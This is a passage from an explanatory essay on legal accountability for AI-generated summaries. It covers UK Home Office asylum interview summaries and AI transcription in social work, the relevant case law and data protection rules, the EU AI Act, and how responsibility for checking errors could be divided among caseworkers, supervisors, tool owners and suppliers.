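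A decision-maker must take reasonable steps to obtain the information she needs. This duty to inquire is named after *Tameside* (1976), a case about a minister who overruled a council's plans for its schools. If Yusuf's claim depends on how the police treated him, and the summary doesn't mention injuries, Ruth can easily check the transcript. If she didn't, the Home Office would struggle to defend a refusal. But in *Balajigari* (2019), the Court of Appeal restated that it is mainly for the public body to decide how far to inquire, and that a court should not intervene merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. A council that fully checked only a sample of its low-stakes summaries would therefore not automatically break the law.

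Officials relied on summaries long before AI, and courts have already ruled on decisions based on incomplete ones. In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986), an Australian minister decided a land claim using a departmental brief that omitted a mining company's evidence about what the grant would cost it. The High Court of Australia held the decision unlawful because he had not considered something he was bound to consider, even though his officials had the evidence on file. The English Court of Appeal followed this approach in *National Association of Health Stores* (2005). If Ruth refuses Yusuf's claim because she sees no sign of injury, the Home Office can't defend the decision by pointing out that page 38 was in the folder. A summary may still leave out detail that the decision-maker doesn't have to consider.

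Delegation is less of a problem. Parliament gives many powers to ministers, and *Carltona* (1943) established that officials can exercise them in a minister's name. A language model is not an official, so *Carltona* doesn't allow it to decide a claim. But Ruth doesn't delegate her decision by reading a summary, and the barristers took the same view of the asylum tools, as they understood them. She would come much closer to delegating it if a drafting tool wrote a refusal letter and she signed it without forming her own view.

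A court can also overturn a decision because of a mistake of fact. *E v Home Secretary* (2004) set four conditions: the mistake concerns an existing fact or the evidence available, the true position is uncontentious and verifiable, the person affected did not cause the mistake, and it played a material part in the reasoning. The mistake about the protest march could meet these conditions, because the transcript shows that Yusuf never mentioned marching. Anyone can also verify that he said he wasn't sure whether police detained him in October, even though the detention itself can't be verified.

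Finally, the process has to be fair. In *Doody* (1993), the House of Lords said that people often can't make useful representations unless they know the gist of what counts against them. The Home Office could argue that Yusuf already has the gist because he has the interview record. That would be a good answer if Ruth had relied on the record, but not if she relied on a summary that differs from it.

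Even when a claimant proves an error, a court must normally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been much the same without the error. Refused asylum claimants also need judicial review less than most claimants, because they can usually appeal to a tribunal that hears the evidence and makes its own decision, although the government has proposed a new appeals body. The public-law duties matter more where there is no full appeal. For example, someone who disagrees with a council's care assessment may only be able to complain or seek judicial review.

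### The barristers' case against the asylum tools

Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson completed their opinion in February 2026, and Open Rights Group, which had commissioned it, published it in March. If an asylum caseworker uses an AI summary as an aid but properly considers all the source material, they see no problem with how she took the evidence into account. They also accept that the tools can be compatible with Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights if safeguards are adequate and a person makes the decision. Article 3 prevents the UK from removing people to places where they face a real risk of torture or inhuman treatment.

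Their argument about inquiry applies more to the department than to Ruth. Because asylum decisions can put lives at risk, they think the Home Office has a heightened duty to find out how well its tools work. It should measure how often each tool is inaccurate, whether the tools make decisions worse or discriminate, and whether another method would save as much time, and it should keep monitoring all this after the rollout. They found that the department had assessed policy search by asking users how confident they were, without measuring accuracy, and had done only limited testing for bias.

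The barristers say courts expect asylum caseworkers to show, in their reasons for each decision, that they properly considered every factor in the claimant's favour. If Ruth reads the summary instead of the transcript, she may miss such a factor without knowing it, or base her decision on a material mistake.

On these points Open Rights Group's barristers mostly describe risks, but they go further on disclosure. They conclude that claimants have a common-law right to know that AI is being used in their case and how, and to receive the summary, and that failing to tell them is "likely to be unlawful". They think the right is strongest for interview summaries, because the claimant is well placed to correct them. One of the cases they cite is *Eisai* (2008), in which the Court of Appeal found it unfair that a public body had not given a drug company a fully working copy of the economic model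 it used to assess the company's product. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because the company couldn't test the figures properly without the model, whereas Yusuf can dispute the facts in a refusal letter using his own copy of the interview record. He can't find out, though, whether Ruth ever read the page that helps him.

Some of the opinion's evidence is weaker than its legal reasoning. The opinion treats 9% as the rate of inaccurate summaries, but specialists removed those summaries before caseworkers saw them. It assumes that policy search gave no references, but the pilot evaluation indicates that it did. It found no clear guidance that caseworkers must consider all the source material, although it quotes a Home Office response that refers to a requirement to review the full transcript. Ministers have since repeated that requirement. A court would therefore probably want to know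 what caseworkers do in practice and whether the department can prove that they do it.

Later events have supported the barristers' argument about inquiry. Specialists failed 22% of the live summaries they sampled, and the department stopped testing policy search. EIN also reports an Open Rights Group analysis of whether the tools save time, which found that since April 2026 the average monthly number of initial decisions has been about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the mean time from interview to decision has risen by 29%. Staffing, policy and the mix of cases could explain both changes, so the figures don't show that the summary tool slowed staff down, but they make it harder for the Home Office to assume that the tool is achieving its purpose.

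The opinion is more cautious about equality law. Public bodies must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, and the barristers could not tell whether the Home Office had met this duty because it had not published its equality assessment. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached the duty by using facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept details secret for commercial reasons, but the court did not accept this as an excuse. Similarly, the Home Office could not simply rely on assurances from the company that built its language model.

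### How the government has answered

The government has set out its position piecemeal, in short parliamentary answers and responses to information requests. Asked how claimants learn about the use of AI, Norris replied in April 2026 that the Home Office gives claimants no details of its processes or tools, and that AI had not changed this. He added that AI does not make decisions. According to an earlier response, the department does not tell claimants because the summary is an additional aid and does not replace the caseworker's review of the full transcript.

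The barristers never claimed that software decides asylum cases, so these replies leave their argument about fairness largely unanswered.

The barristers also found that in several respects the department was not, or might not be, following the *AI Playbook for the UK Government*, official guidance from February 2025. Under the Playbook, departments should be open about where they use AI and make people aware of a system so that they can contest what it does. When asked whether the department had used the Playbook for its asylum tools, Norris said that it follows government guidance for all AI development but that the asylum pilots predated the Playbook. The pilots did end in December 2024, but both tools went into full use after the Playbook appeared. Alsherif and Deen describe his answer as confirmation that the department did not follow the Playbook's principles, but he did not say this.

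A breach of the Playbook would probably not be unlawful in itself. The barristers thought courts were unlikely to accept that departments have a legal duty to follow the document as a whole. They expect courts to use it as a guide to what is reasonable and fair.

As of late October 2026, no court appears to have ruled on either tool. The opinion is legal advice to a campaign group, and a judge could reject it. Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* presents it as opening the way to challenges by claimants who believe AI has been used in their cases. Claimants who don't know that AI was used will have difficulty bringing a challenge.

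### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions, with safeguards, for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. An asylum refusal has legal effects, but if Ruth makes the decision, it seems to fall outside the rule because it isn't based "solely" on automated processing.

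The Court of Justice of the European Union complicated this in *SCHUFA* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information because it considered the details a trade secret. It also argued that lenders made the decisions, not SCHUFA.

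The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the decision to the applicant, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could say that the lender had decided. Putting a person at the end of the process therefore doesn't always avoid Article 22.

*SCHUFA* concerned credit scores, not generated text, and extending it to an ordinary AI summary would be a big step. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led the lender to refuse. A caseworker can rely just as heavily on an AI summary of an interview, but the summary doesn't point to an outcome, and two caseworkers could read the same one and decide differently. The argument for extending *SCHUFA* would be stronger if the tool added "account inconsistent, low credibility"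 at the end, particularly if caseworkers nearly always refused such claims.

The ruling came after Brexit, so it does not bind UK courts, though they may take it into account. The UK has since replaced its version of Article 22 with rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which have applied since February 2026. Under these rules, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person.

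The new rules allow fully automated decisions in more situations than before, but public bodies must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, contest the decision and get a person to intervene. The limits remain tighter for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health or political opinions, which most asylum files contain.

The Act doesn't define "meaningful", though ministers can add detail by regulation. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, had already said in its *Guidance on AI and data protection* that reviewers must do more than routinely apply the system's recommendations. They need the authority and competence to disagree with a recommendation, and they should weigh it up and consider all the available input data. The ICO put the guidance under review after the Act passed in June 2025.

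By these standards, Ruth's involvement is meaningful if she reads the transcript and makes up her own mind, but not if she signs a machine-written refusal without reading it. The case is harder if she thinks carefully about the decision but has read only the summary. She has the authority to decide either way, but she hasn't considered the input data. Still, the summary contains no decision for her to rubber-stamp, so a court would probably find that she made the decision herself and made it badly. Yusuf would then have a better argument in public law than under the rules on automated decisions.

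### The right to a correct record

Other data protection rules apply regardless of how much a person was involved. Personal data must be accurate, and the Data Protection Act 2018 defines inaccurate data as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact". The mention of the protest march is incorrect. The line "Police detained him again in October" is arguably misleading because it leaves out Yusuf's doubt.

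The law also covers omissions, at least in principle. People can have incomplete data about them completed, if necessary by adding their own statement. Whether data is incomplete depends on its purpose. A summary meant to help assess an asylum claim is hard to call complete if it leaves out a hospital visit after detention.

The public body normally has a month to respond. If it corrects the summary, it must also tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. In Yusuf's case, that would include the council that received the summary omitting his broken wrist. The department doesn't have to destroy the tool's original output. The ICO accepts that an organisation may keep a record of a mistake if the record clearly shows that it was one, so the false line can stay in an audit log.

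To use this right, Yusuf first has to find out that the summary exists. He can request a copy of the personal data the Home Office holds about him, which should include the summary of his interview if the department kept it. But he normally has only 14 days after a refusal to lodge an appeal, so the deadline could pass before he gets the file, although the hearing would come later.

The department could try to withhold the summary under an exemption for immigration control, which covers most of the relevant rights, including access, but not correction. The exemption applies only where using the right would be likely to prejudice immigration control. Open Rights Group's barristers could not foresee how letting a claimant correct a summary would do that, and it is hard to see what harm would result, since he already has the transcript.

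### Whether people must be told about AI

UK law does not expressly require public bodies to tell people when AI has summarised their evidence. Data protection law requires bodies to explain why they use people's data and who receives it, but the duty to disclose automated decision-making applies only when no person is meaningfully involved. The barristers argue that the general duty to be transparent also covers the summary tool, and that the Home Office breaches it by not disclosing the tool's use. That is plausible, but a court could decide that a general privacy notice is enough.

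According to Open Rights Group, the government's public register of algorithms still listed neither asylum tool in October 2026. The register helps journalists, researchers and lawyers, but even if it listed the tools, it wouldn't tell Yusuf whether anyone had used one on his file.

A notice would take little extra work, because the Home Office already gives claimants a copy of the interview record. It could send the summary with the record and ask for corrections before the decision. The claimant is the person most likely to notice a missing fact, but would need time to read the summary, and perhaps an interpreter or a lawyer, which might use up some of the time saved.

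### The EU AI Act

The EU has the most detailed rules on human oversight. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on providers, who develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and on deployers, who use them in their work. The oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. They wouldn't apply to Ruth, whose department uses its tools in the UK for UK decisions, but they could apply to a counterpart in the Dutch immigration service.

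The Act's high-risk uses include evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, and helping authorities examine asylum applications, including assessing the reliability of evidence. Child protection is not listed separately, although some tools social workers use might count as evaluating eligibility for services.

An asylum summary tool seems to belong on that list, but the Act exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing decisions. A system can qualify by performing only a "preparatory task" for an assessment. The Act's introductory text gives the example of file-handling software that indexes, searches and processes text. A provider could argue that summarising a transcript is the same kind of work, but would have to document why it considers the tool exempt.

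The argument is weak if caseworkers use the summary in place of the transcript. Unlike indexing, summarising leaves out some of the evidence, and omitting a broken wrist, for example, could change the result. Whether a tool qualifies for the exemption may therefore depend on how caseworkers use it, which the provider cannot fully control. The exemption is also unavailable if the system profiles people.

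Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions, including in asylum work. The Act doesn't require a second person to check summaries.

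Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. They must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. The Act is clearer than UK law on this last point.

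"Support" could be the most useful word in Article 26, because even a trained caseworker with full authority can't oversee a tool if she has eight minutes per file. But the Act sets no minimum time or maximum caseload, so courts and regulators would have to decide whether "support" includes enough time for oversight.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for the listed uses on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will start on 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act as adopted gave public authorities until August 2030 to comply for systems already on the market when the duties start. An asylum office could therefore use an existing summary tool for several more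 years before the oversight rules apply to it.

### Rules that name an accountable official

Canada and Australia have both required departments to name somebody who answers for their use of AI. Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019 and updated in June 2025, the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme is responsible unless the head of the department names someone else. That official must complete an impact assessment before the system goes live. The assessment places the system on one of four levels, and at the two highest a person must make the final decision. The directive covers technology that assists human judgement as well as technology that replaces it, so it still applies when a person is involved in the decision.

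Australia's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* has required each agency since 2024 to appoint an official accountable for carrying out the policy and to publish a statement about its use of AI. Version 2.0, in force since December 2025, also requires a named owner for each use of AI that is in scope under the policy's criteria. This owner's role is close to that of tool owner, and it matters because one official can't know the faults of every tool in a large agency.

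| Rules | Who must be named or assigned | Do they cover a summary that a person reads? | Must the person affected be told? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | A senior official for the programme | Probably, if it supports a decision about someone | Generally yes, by a notice before the decision |
| Australia's policy | An official for the agency and an owner for each use in scope | Depends on the agency's assessment of that use | No individual notice; the agency publishes a general statement |
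| EU AI Act | Competent people to oversee each high-risk system | Only if the tool is high-risk | Yes, if the tool is high-risk |
| UK transparency register | A senior responsible owner, in the tool's record | Yes, if the tool significantly influences decisions | No individual notice |

Canada's rules offer Yusuf the most, since they provide for both a named official and notice to the person affected. But they are set out in a directive to government staff, which is easier to change than an Act of Parliament, and the department completes the assessment that determines how strictly they apply. An official who described the summary tool as just office software could keep it out of the process.

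### What courts expect of lawyers

The clearest rulings on unchecked AI material concern lawyers. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a homeless man challenged a council's decision about his housing. His barrister's written argument cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using AI, but the High Court concluded that she had either used it or deliberately included false citations. The judges considered the case together with *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, in which 18 of 45 cited cases did not exist and the solicitor had relied on research his client had done with AI.

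The court held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, so the solicitor could not blame his client. The court referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators and warned that more serious cases could lead to contempt proceedings.

Lee notes in *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority* that the court called for leadership, training and regulation as well as individual responsibility. Heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical steps to ensure that everyone in their organisation knows and follows the rules, and the judges said that courts would ask in future cases whether they had done so. It would be worth asking the same question of a department whose caseworker had approved a false summary.

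The warnings have not stopped the problem. Lee had counted at least 38 UK decisions involving invented material, 21 of them involving people representing themselves and ten involving lawyers. He finds that some errors, such as misstating the facts of a real case, are much harder to detect than a case that doesn't exist. Mondaq's *Upper Tribunal Observes That Uploading Confidential Documents Into Open-source AI Tools Waives* puts the number of reported cases with fake citations in England and Wales at around fifty.

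The Upper Tribunal's immigration and asylum chamber has since applied the same principles to supervisors. In a November 2025 judgment, it said that a solicitor who delegates work remains responsible for supervising it and ensuring that it is accurate. A solicitor who fails to warn junior staff about using non-specialist AI for legal research, or fails to make appropriate checks, is likely to be referred to a regulator.

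Ruth is not a lawyer and does not owe the court a lawyer's duties, so these rulings don't bind her. They also concern legal research, not evidence. But a government lawyer who defended Ruth's refusal would have a duty not to mislead the court, and would be unwise to repeat the October date from the summary without looking at page 31.

The tribunal has also changed its claim form for judicial review. According to Mondaq, legal representatives must now sign a statement that each authority they cite exists, can be found using the citation given and supports the point they cite it for. This is much more specific than an "approve" button, and a department could ask caseworkers to confirm the same things about the statements in a summary. The form doesn't cover cases that a lawyer has left out, but lawyers have a separate professional duty to tell the court about relevant decisions that go against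 them. A caseworker's form would also need a question about missing facts.

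## Ways of dividing responsibility

Somebody has to decide that looking for missing facts is Ruth's job before a form can ask whether she has done it. UK law leaves most of that decision to the public body. The best evidence on the results comes from social work, because councils adopted AI transcription quickly and tended to leave the checking to whoever had held the conversation.

### What social workers said about checking

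For its February 2026 study, the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. The interviews ran from spring to autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), which advises people on social care law. Most of the social workers were enthusiastic about the tools, but they also described errors. Besides the invented suicidal thoughts, Professional Social Work Magazine reports "gibberish", wrong names and, in one child's file, a passage about somebody's cat.

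In CELCIS's webinar transcript, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, said that some social workers spend two minutes looking for glaring errors before pasting the document into the council's system, while others go through it line by line and save no time. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that some spent hours. The councils expected social workers to check and correct the documents, and the social workers accepted this as part of their professional ethics. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the study's fourth finding, that social workers "assume full responsibility" for the tools, although they disagree about how reliable the tools are and what a human in the loop should do.

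Interviews like these can show that such errors reach real case files and that people with the same duty carry it out very differently, but not how common the errors are. If four interviewees mention wrong names, that doesn't mean 10% of records contain one, and people with experience of a tool may like it more than those who gave up on it. Bruff said it was hard to give a frequency because councils' own evaluations mostly measure time saved. The interviews also don't show whether an hour of checking catches more errors than two minutes. Finding that out would require comparing finished records with recordings.

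People may also be poor judges of their own checking. No interviewee said that errors had got through in their own work, but some worried about errors in their colleagues' records.

Managers influenced how much time was left for checking. One manager wanted to test whether social workers could make two home visits a day instead of one, according to Professional Social Work Magazine. A social worker told the researchers that her team talked about how much time the tool saved "rather than a quality aspect". At one council that had bought a tool to reduce its backlog, Bruff said, social workers got through many more cases but still worked very long hours.

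### What professional bodies expect

The British Association of Social Workers (BASW), the profession's membership body, states in *Generative AI and Social Work* (2025) that accountability for using AI output "ultimately sits with you as the social worker". It also says employers should train staff, name a senior practice lead, keep evaluating the tool, and not use the time it saves to justify bigger caseloads or job cuts.

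BASW's guidance is stricter on social workers than on employers. A social worker who uses AI on a private device without permission takes on more liability if something goes wrong. BASW adds that employers shouldn't expect staff to use a tool without training, but it doesn't say that an untrained social worker carries less blame. This gap is strange, particularly as BASW saw limited evidence that AI was effective or appropriate in social work, according to Community Care's *First practice guidance for AI in social work warns of bias*.

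Social Work England, the profession's regulator, has not settled the matter either. One of its executive directors, Blackmore (2026), writes in *Innovation, AI and social work practice* that AI cannot replace professional judgement and that governance and oversight are "key". In May 2026 the regulator held a discussion with senior social workers, academics and people with experience of care. *Exploring AI in social work practice* (Social Work England, 2026) reports that they considered whether guidance could stop problems with AI from becoming fitness-to-practise cases, which decide whether a social worker can keep practising. Some participants worried that detailed instructions would weaken the idea that each social worker is responsible for their own use of AI.

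A rule that a social worker must compare every mention of self-harm with the recording would tell her in advance what she has to account for, so the worry that it would make her less accountable seems mistaken. Without such a rule, a panel has to decide afterwards whether two minutes of checking was enough. Participants also made a better argument against detailed rules, that they go out of date quickly.

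Social Work England's *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work education* reports that the lack of a national framework left social workers and employers unsure what to do, and often kept them from adopting AI. In the United States, the Moritz Center for Societal Impact (2026) surveyed 1,179 social workers and found that AI was rapidly becoming routine, with little clear guidance on best practice.

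### What carers considered fair

Meers and colleagues asked 1,102 carers in England to judge an invented case in which a social worker visits Alex, who needs help because of a mobility problem, and decides what support Alex should get. Each carer read one of three versions, assigned at random. The social worker either typed notes, used an AI summary after reviewing and correcting it, or used an AI summary without checking it against the recording. The scores below are the percentage of carers who agreed with each statement minus the percentage who disagreed.

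| The process... | Typed notes | AI summary, checked | AI summary, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| gave enough information for a fair decision | 38.6 | 42.9 | −14.2 |
| was transparent | 35.4 | 41.1 | −20.0 |
| respected Alex's privacy | 52.5 | 15.3 | −2.8 |
| treated Alex as a person | 52.8 | 27.3 | −17.2 |
| gave Alex enough control | 18.1 | 5.6 | −43.7 |

On six of the study's nine measures, average ratings of the checked summary did not differ significantly from those of typed notes. Checking did not remove the concerns about privacy or about treating Alex as a case.

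The carers were not a representative sample, and they were judging a story rather than their own assessment. They also read that the social worker had made sure the summary was accurate, so a council whose staff glance at the output for two minutes can't claim their support. In written comments, many who cautiously accepted the technology wanted the person assessed to have a chance to see and correct the summary, a chance Yusuf doesn't have.

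### When the caseworker answers for what she uses

The councils in the Ada Lovelace study had the simplest arrangement, in which whoever uses the output is responsible for it. This makes good sense in social work, because a social worker who has just talked to a client can recognise an invented remark without replaying the recording. *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026), a study based on 17 interviews about AI in UK public services, reports that a social worker caught a similar error. The social worker asked Copilot to summarise an assessment, and it "called out something completely different". The interviewee who described the incident said the client might have got the wrong care plan if she hadn't read the summary.

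The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the main danger of this arrangement in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person who had little control over a complex system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots made serious mistakes, but they had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude and had to take over at an especially difficult moment.

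Social workers fit Elish's description in some respects. They don't choose the model, can't inspect it and often don't set their own caseloads. Parker argues that they may be taking on risks they can't assess, such as slight but persistent gender bias in summaries.

In other respects they have more control than the pilots did. Many decide when to use the tool, and they can rewrite every line before it enters the file. Stephen Morgan, head of social work at Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland, said at the CELCIS webinar that the council required training for 1,100 staff but left use of the tool voluntary, and that about 300 use it regularly. Parker and Bruff both warn that social workers could face consequences, but neither cites one who was disciplined for a tool's error. Blame can also reach senior staff, since the investigation into the West Midlands Police report includes a retired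 chief constable.

Whether someone is in a moral crumple zone therefore depends on the error. A social worker can reasonably be held accountable if she has time to read a summary of a conversation she held that morning and still files it with a false report of suicidal thoughts. But if the summary makes a woman's needs sound a little milder than a man's, the social worker has no way to know. Blaming her for this would draw attention away from the tool's flaw and leave the bias in everyone else's files.

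### Whether human oversight excuses a bad tool

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that policies calling for people to oversee government algorithms can do harm even if nobody is blamed unfairly. He examined 41 of them and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies call for, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed tools. An agency can adopt a tool without showing that it works, since a person will supposedly catch its mistakes. Green would make the agency justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would review both before the agency could adopt the tool.

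The evidence from social work is mixed on whether people can check AI-generated material. Social workers caught a false report of suicidal thoughts and a badly wrong assessment summary. But researchers only hear about the errors that people catch, so these cases don't show how many were missed.

Green's point about legitimacy fits the evidence better. Bruff found that people in the industry constantly referred to the human in the loop but rarely agreed on what it meant. In the York experiment, adding a check raised the score for "enough information for a fair decision" by 57 points. A council that promises a check may gain much of that approval whether its staff spend two minutes or an hour on it. The experiment doesn't prove this, because the carers read about a real check and might have objected to an empty one.

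There are two reasons not to apply Green's remedy in full. First, he was writing mainly about algorithms that score people or recommend decisions, whereas the alternative to a transcription tool is an overworked social worker's notes. Parker accepts that the tool's output, used responsibly, may be at least as good as those notes. Second, delay may lead staff to use unapproved tools. Interviewees told Lyu and colleagues that council staff were secretly putting sensitive case notes into ChatGPT, and some blamed slow progress on approved tools.

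One reasonable compromise is to require Green's evidence during a small pilot and before any wider rollout. Morgan's council began with one team, which would have been a good opportunity to compare records with recordings, but the results he described were mostly about time saved and staff wellbeing.

### Why keep personal responsibility

Elish and Green give good reasons to hold institutions accountable, but those reasons don't justify releasing Ruth from responsibility, because some errors are visible only to the person using the summary. For example, an audit of last month's files won't stop her from including a protest march that never happened in today's letter.

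Making Ruth responsible for what she approves also gives her grounds to tell her manager that she won't approve a summary she hasn't had time to check. If only the department were responsible, he could reply that accuracy wasn't her concern. Morgan said he would refuse to use a tool that could enter notes directly into the case system, because a member of staff has to take responsibility for each record. Some councils are considering automating this step, while others keep it manual to give the social worker a moment to check the notes.

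The experiments on accountability are only modest evidence that responsibility alone makes people check better. Making Ruth responsible can't help her find errors she has no way of seeing from her desk, so other people have to answer for those.

### When somebody else checks first

A separate verifier could read each summary before Ruth sees it, as Home Office specialists did in the pilot. Verifiers who read hundreds of summaries learn how a tool tends to fail, and they don't have to write decision letters to a deadline.

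In social work, the verifier wasn't at the visit, so he would have to listen to the recording to check the account. For an hour's visit, that takes about an hour, and it means another stranger hears a private conversation. These objections are weaker in asylum casework. Ruth didn't attend Yusuf's interview either, so a verifier with the transcript starts out knowing as much as she does about what Yusuf said.

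The value of a check depends largely on what the verifier looks for. In Dumfries and Galloway, first-line managers check that records are personal to the child or family and don't look as though AI wrote them. This discourages generic text, but it could also remove useful clues that a record was AI-generated. In the Victorian child protection case, odd phrasing was one of the signs that somebody had used ChatGPT. Bruff wants decision-makers to be able to identify AI-generated records more easily. A manager who improved a record's style without comparing it with its source would make its errors harder to notice.

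### When the public body answers for the tool

A public body can see patterns that no caseworker can. Suppose Ruth's summary tool leaves out an injury in 2% of cases. If she handles 20 cases a month, she will get one of these summaries about every ten weeks, and she probably won't notice the omission. If the tool's owner has specialists check 203 summaries against their transcripts, the number the Home Office sampled, they should find about four with an injury missing. He can also change the prompt or stop using the tool, which Ruth can't, so it is fair for him to answer for the error rate. The department should answer for the working conditions, including how much of the time the tool saves is spent on checking. Parker argues that councils should protect that time for reviewing the output.

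However, an organisation such as a council that accepts responsibility only in general terms may apologise to the client and keep using the same tool. Interviewees in Lyu and colleagues' study also described a "liability mismatch" between those formally responsible for overseeing AI and those with the authority or ability to act. Appointing a tool owner with no budget for tests and no power to suspend the tool would only shift the blame to someone more senior who also could not fix the problem.

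Naming the tool owner, giving that person the power to stop the tool and publishing its error rate would deal with much of this. Expertise is harder to supply. One interviewee cited official figures that only 2% of local public sector staff have a background in digital, data or technology, compared with 6% across the public sector. Small councils can't all run good tests, and having each of them test the same product would be wasteful. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends that central government extend its own pilots and set up a What Works Centre to collect and share evidence on AI in public services. Each council would still have to test the tool on a few of its own cases, because its templates and clients may differ from those of other councils.

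### When the supplier answers for defects

Usually only the supplier knows when the software has changed, and it can fix a fault for every customer at once. At the CELCIS webinar, Bruff asked whether social workers should bear responsibility for decisions that companies make in Silicon Valley. There seems to be little reason to hold social workers responsible for faults in the software itself.

A defect can be hard to tell from a poor choice by the customer. Morgan said the "general meeting" template in Magic Notes includes talk about the weather and football, while a formal supervision template leaves it out. If a record omits something a child said in passing, the supplier may blame the template, which the council may have designed. Magic Notes also runs on other companies' models, so the company that signed the contract may not have caused the fault. Even if a supplier pays damages, it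 can't take over the council's duty to the child.

Disclosure avoids some of these arguments because it doesn't depend on who caused an error. A supplier can state how well its tool works for people with strong accents or speech impediments, since academic research suggests such tools can perform worse for them. It can also list known faults and announce changes to the model before they take effect.

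Getting suppliers to agree may be harder. A council digital lead told Lyu and colleagues that councils were to some extent "at the mercy of vendors", who did not always act on feedback promptly. A single council has little bargaining power, but councils buying together could refuse any contract without these terms.

### Who does what in Yusuf's case

None of these arrangements covers every task, so the table combines them for the AI summary of Yusuf's interview. "Does" marks the person or company that carries out a task, and "answers" marks whoever has to explain it and face the consequences. The table is a proposal, not a description of how the Home Office works. Asterisks mark the cells people are most likely to dispute.

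| Task | Caseworker (Ruth) | Supervisor | Tool owner | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the tool | – | – | Does and answers | Does its own tests; answers for disclosing the results* |
| Check existence and support | Does and answers | Answers for the time allowed | Answers for providing page references | – |
| Check for omissions | Does and answers, if assigned* | Answers for assigning it* | Answers for how often the tool omits facts | – |
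| Flag doubt | Does and answers | Does, when sending material to others | Answers for whether flags survive copying | Answers for disclosing known weak points |
| Approve | Does and answers, within her stated scope | – | – | – |
| Audit | – | Does, on another team's files* | Answers* | Provides logs |
| Correct errors | Does and answers, in Yusuf's file | Answers for telling the council | Answers for the same error in other files | Does and answers, for software defects |
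| Suspend the tool | Can refuse one summary | Does, for a few days* | Does and answers | Answers for warning of faults |

The dispute over omissions is the most important. Ruth is well placed to recognize that an omitted hospital visit matters, but she would have to read all 50 pages to find it, and the department bought the tool partly to save her time. If her supervisor assigns her the check but gives her only enough time to read the summary, he has given her a task she can't do. He should either allow the time or accept a record that says "omissions not checked". If he accepts that record, he is responsible for the decision not to check, and Ruth is responsible only for honestly recording that she didn't.

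A supplier may resist disclosing its test results because competitors could use them, or because results from clean recordings don't predict how well the tool will work with an interpreter on a video link. The second reason is sound, so the tool owner also has to test the tool, but it doesn't justify withholding a known weakness from the owner.

Supervisors and the tool owner both have a conflict of interest in audits, because supervisors want their own teams to look careful and the tool owner probably recommended the tool. Supervisors could audit each other's teams and send the results to an official senior to the tool owner. The tool owner would still be responsible for acting on the results.

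People disagree about who should be able to suspend the tool, because the person who first sees a problem may not be able to stop it. If three caseworkers find missing injuries in one morning, their supervisor shouldn't have to wait for a monthly meeting. But if every supervisor could switch the tool off indefinitely, Yusuf's claim might be handled differently depending on which office had it. A pause of a few days, reported at once to the tool owner, would give the owner time to investigate.

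### What makes an assignment fair

It is fair to hold someone accountable for a check only if they have time to do it, access to the original source, training in how the tool fails, and authority to refuse the output. Lacking any one of these can make the check impossible. For example, a caseworker with an hour to spare still can't do the check if she can't open the transcript.

Morgan's council has its supplier delete transcripts within 90 days. This protects families' privacy, but if a mother complains in the fifth month that the record misquotes her, neither she nor the social worker can prove what she said. The council could keep transcripts for longer when a record is likely to be challenged, for example in court proceedings. If it doesn't, it shouldn't hold the social worker responsible for the accuracy of a record that nobody can check.

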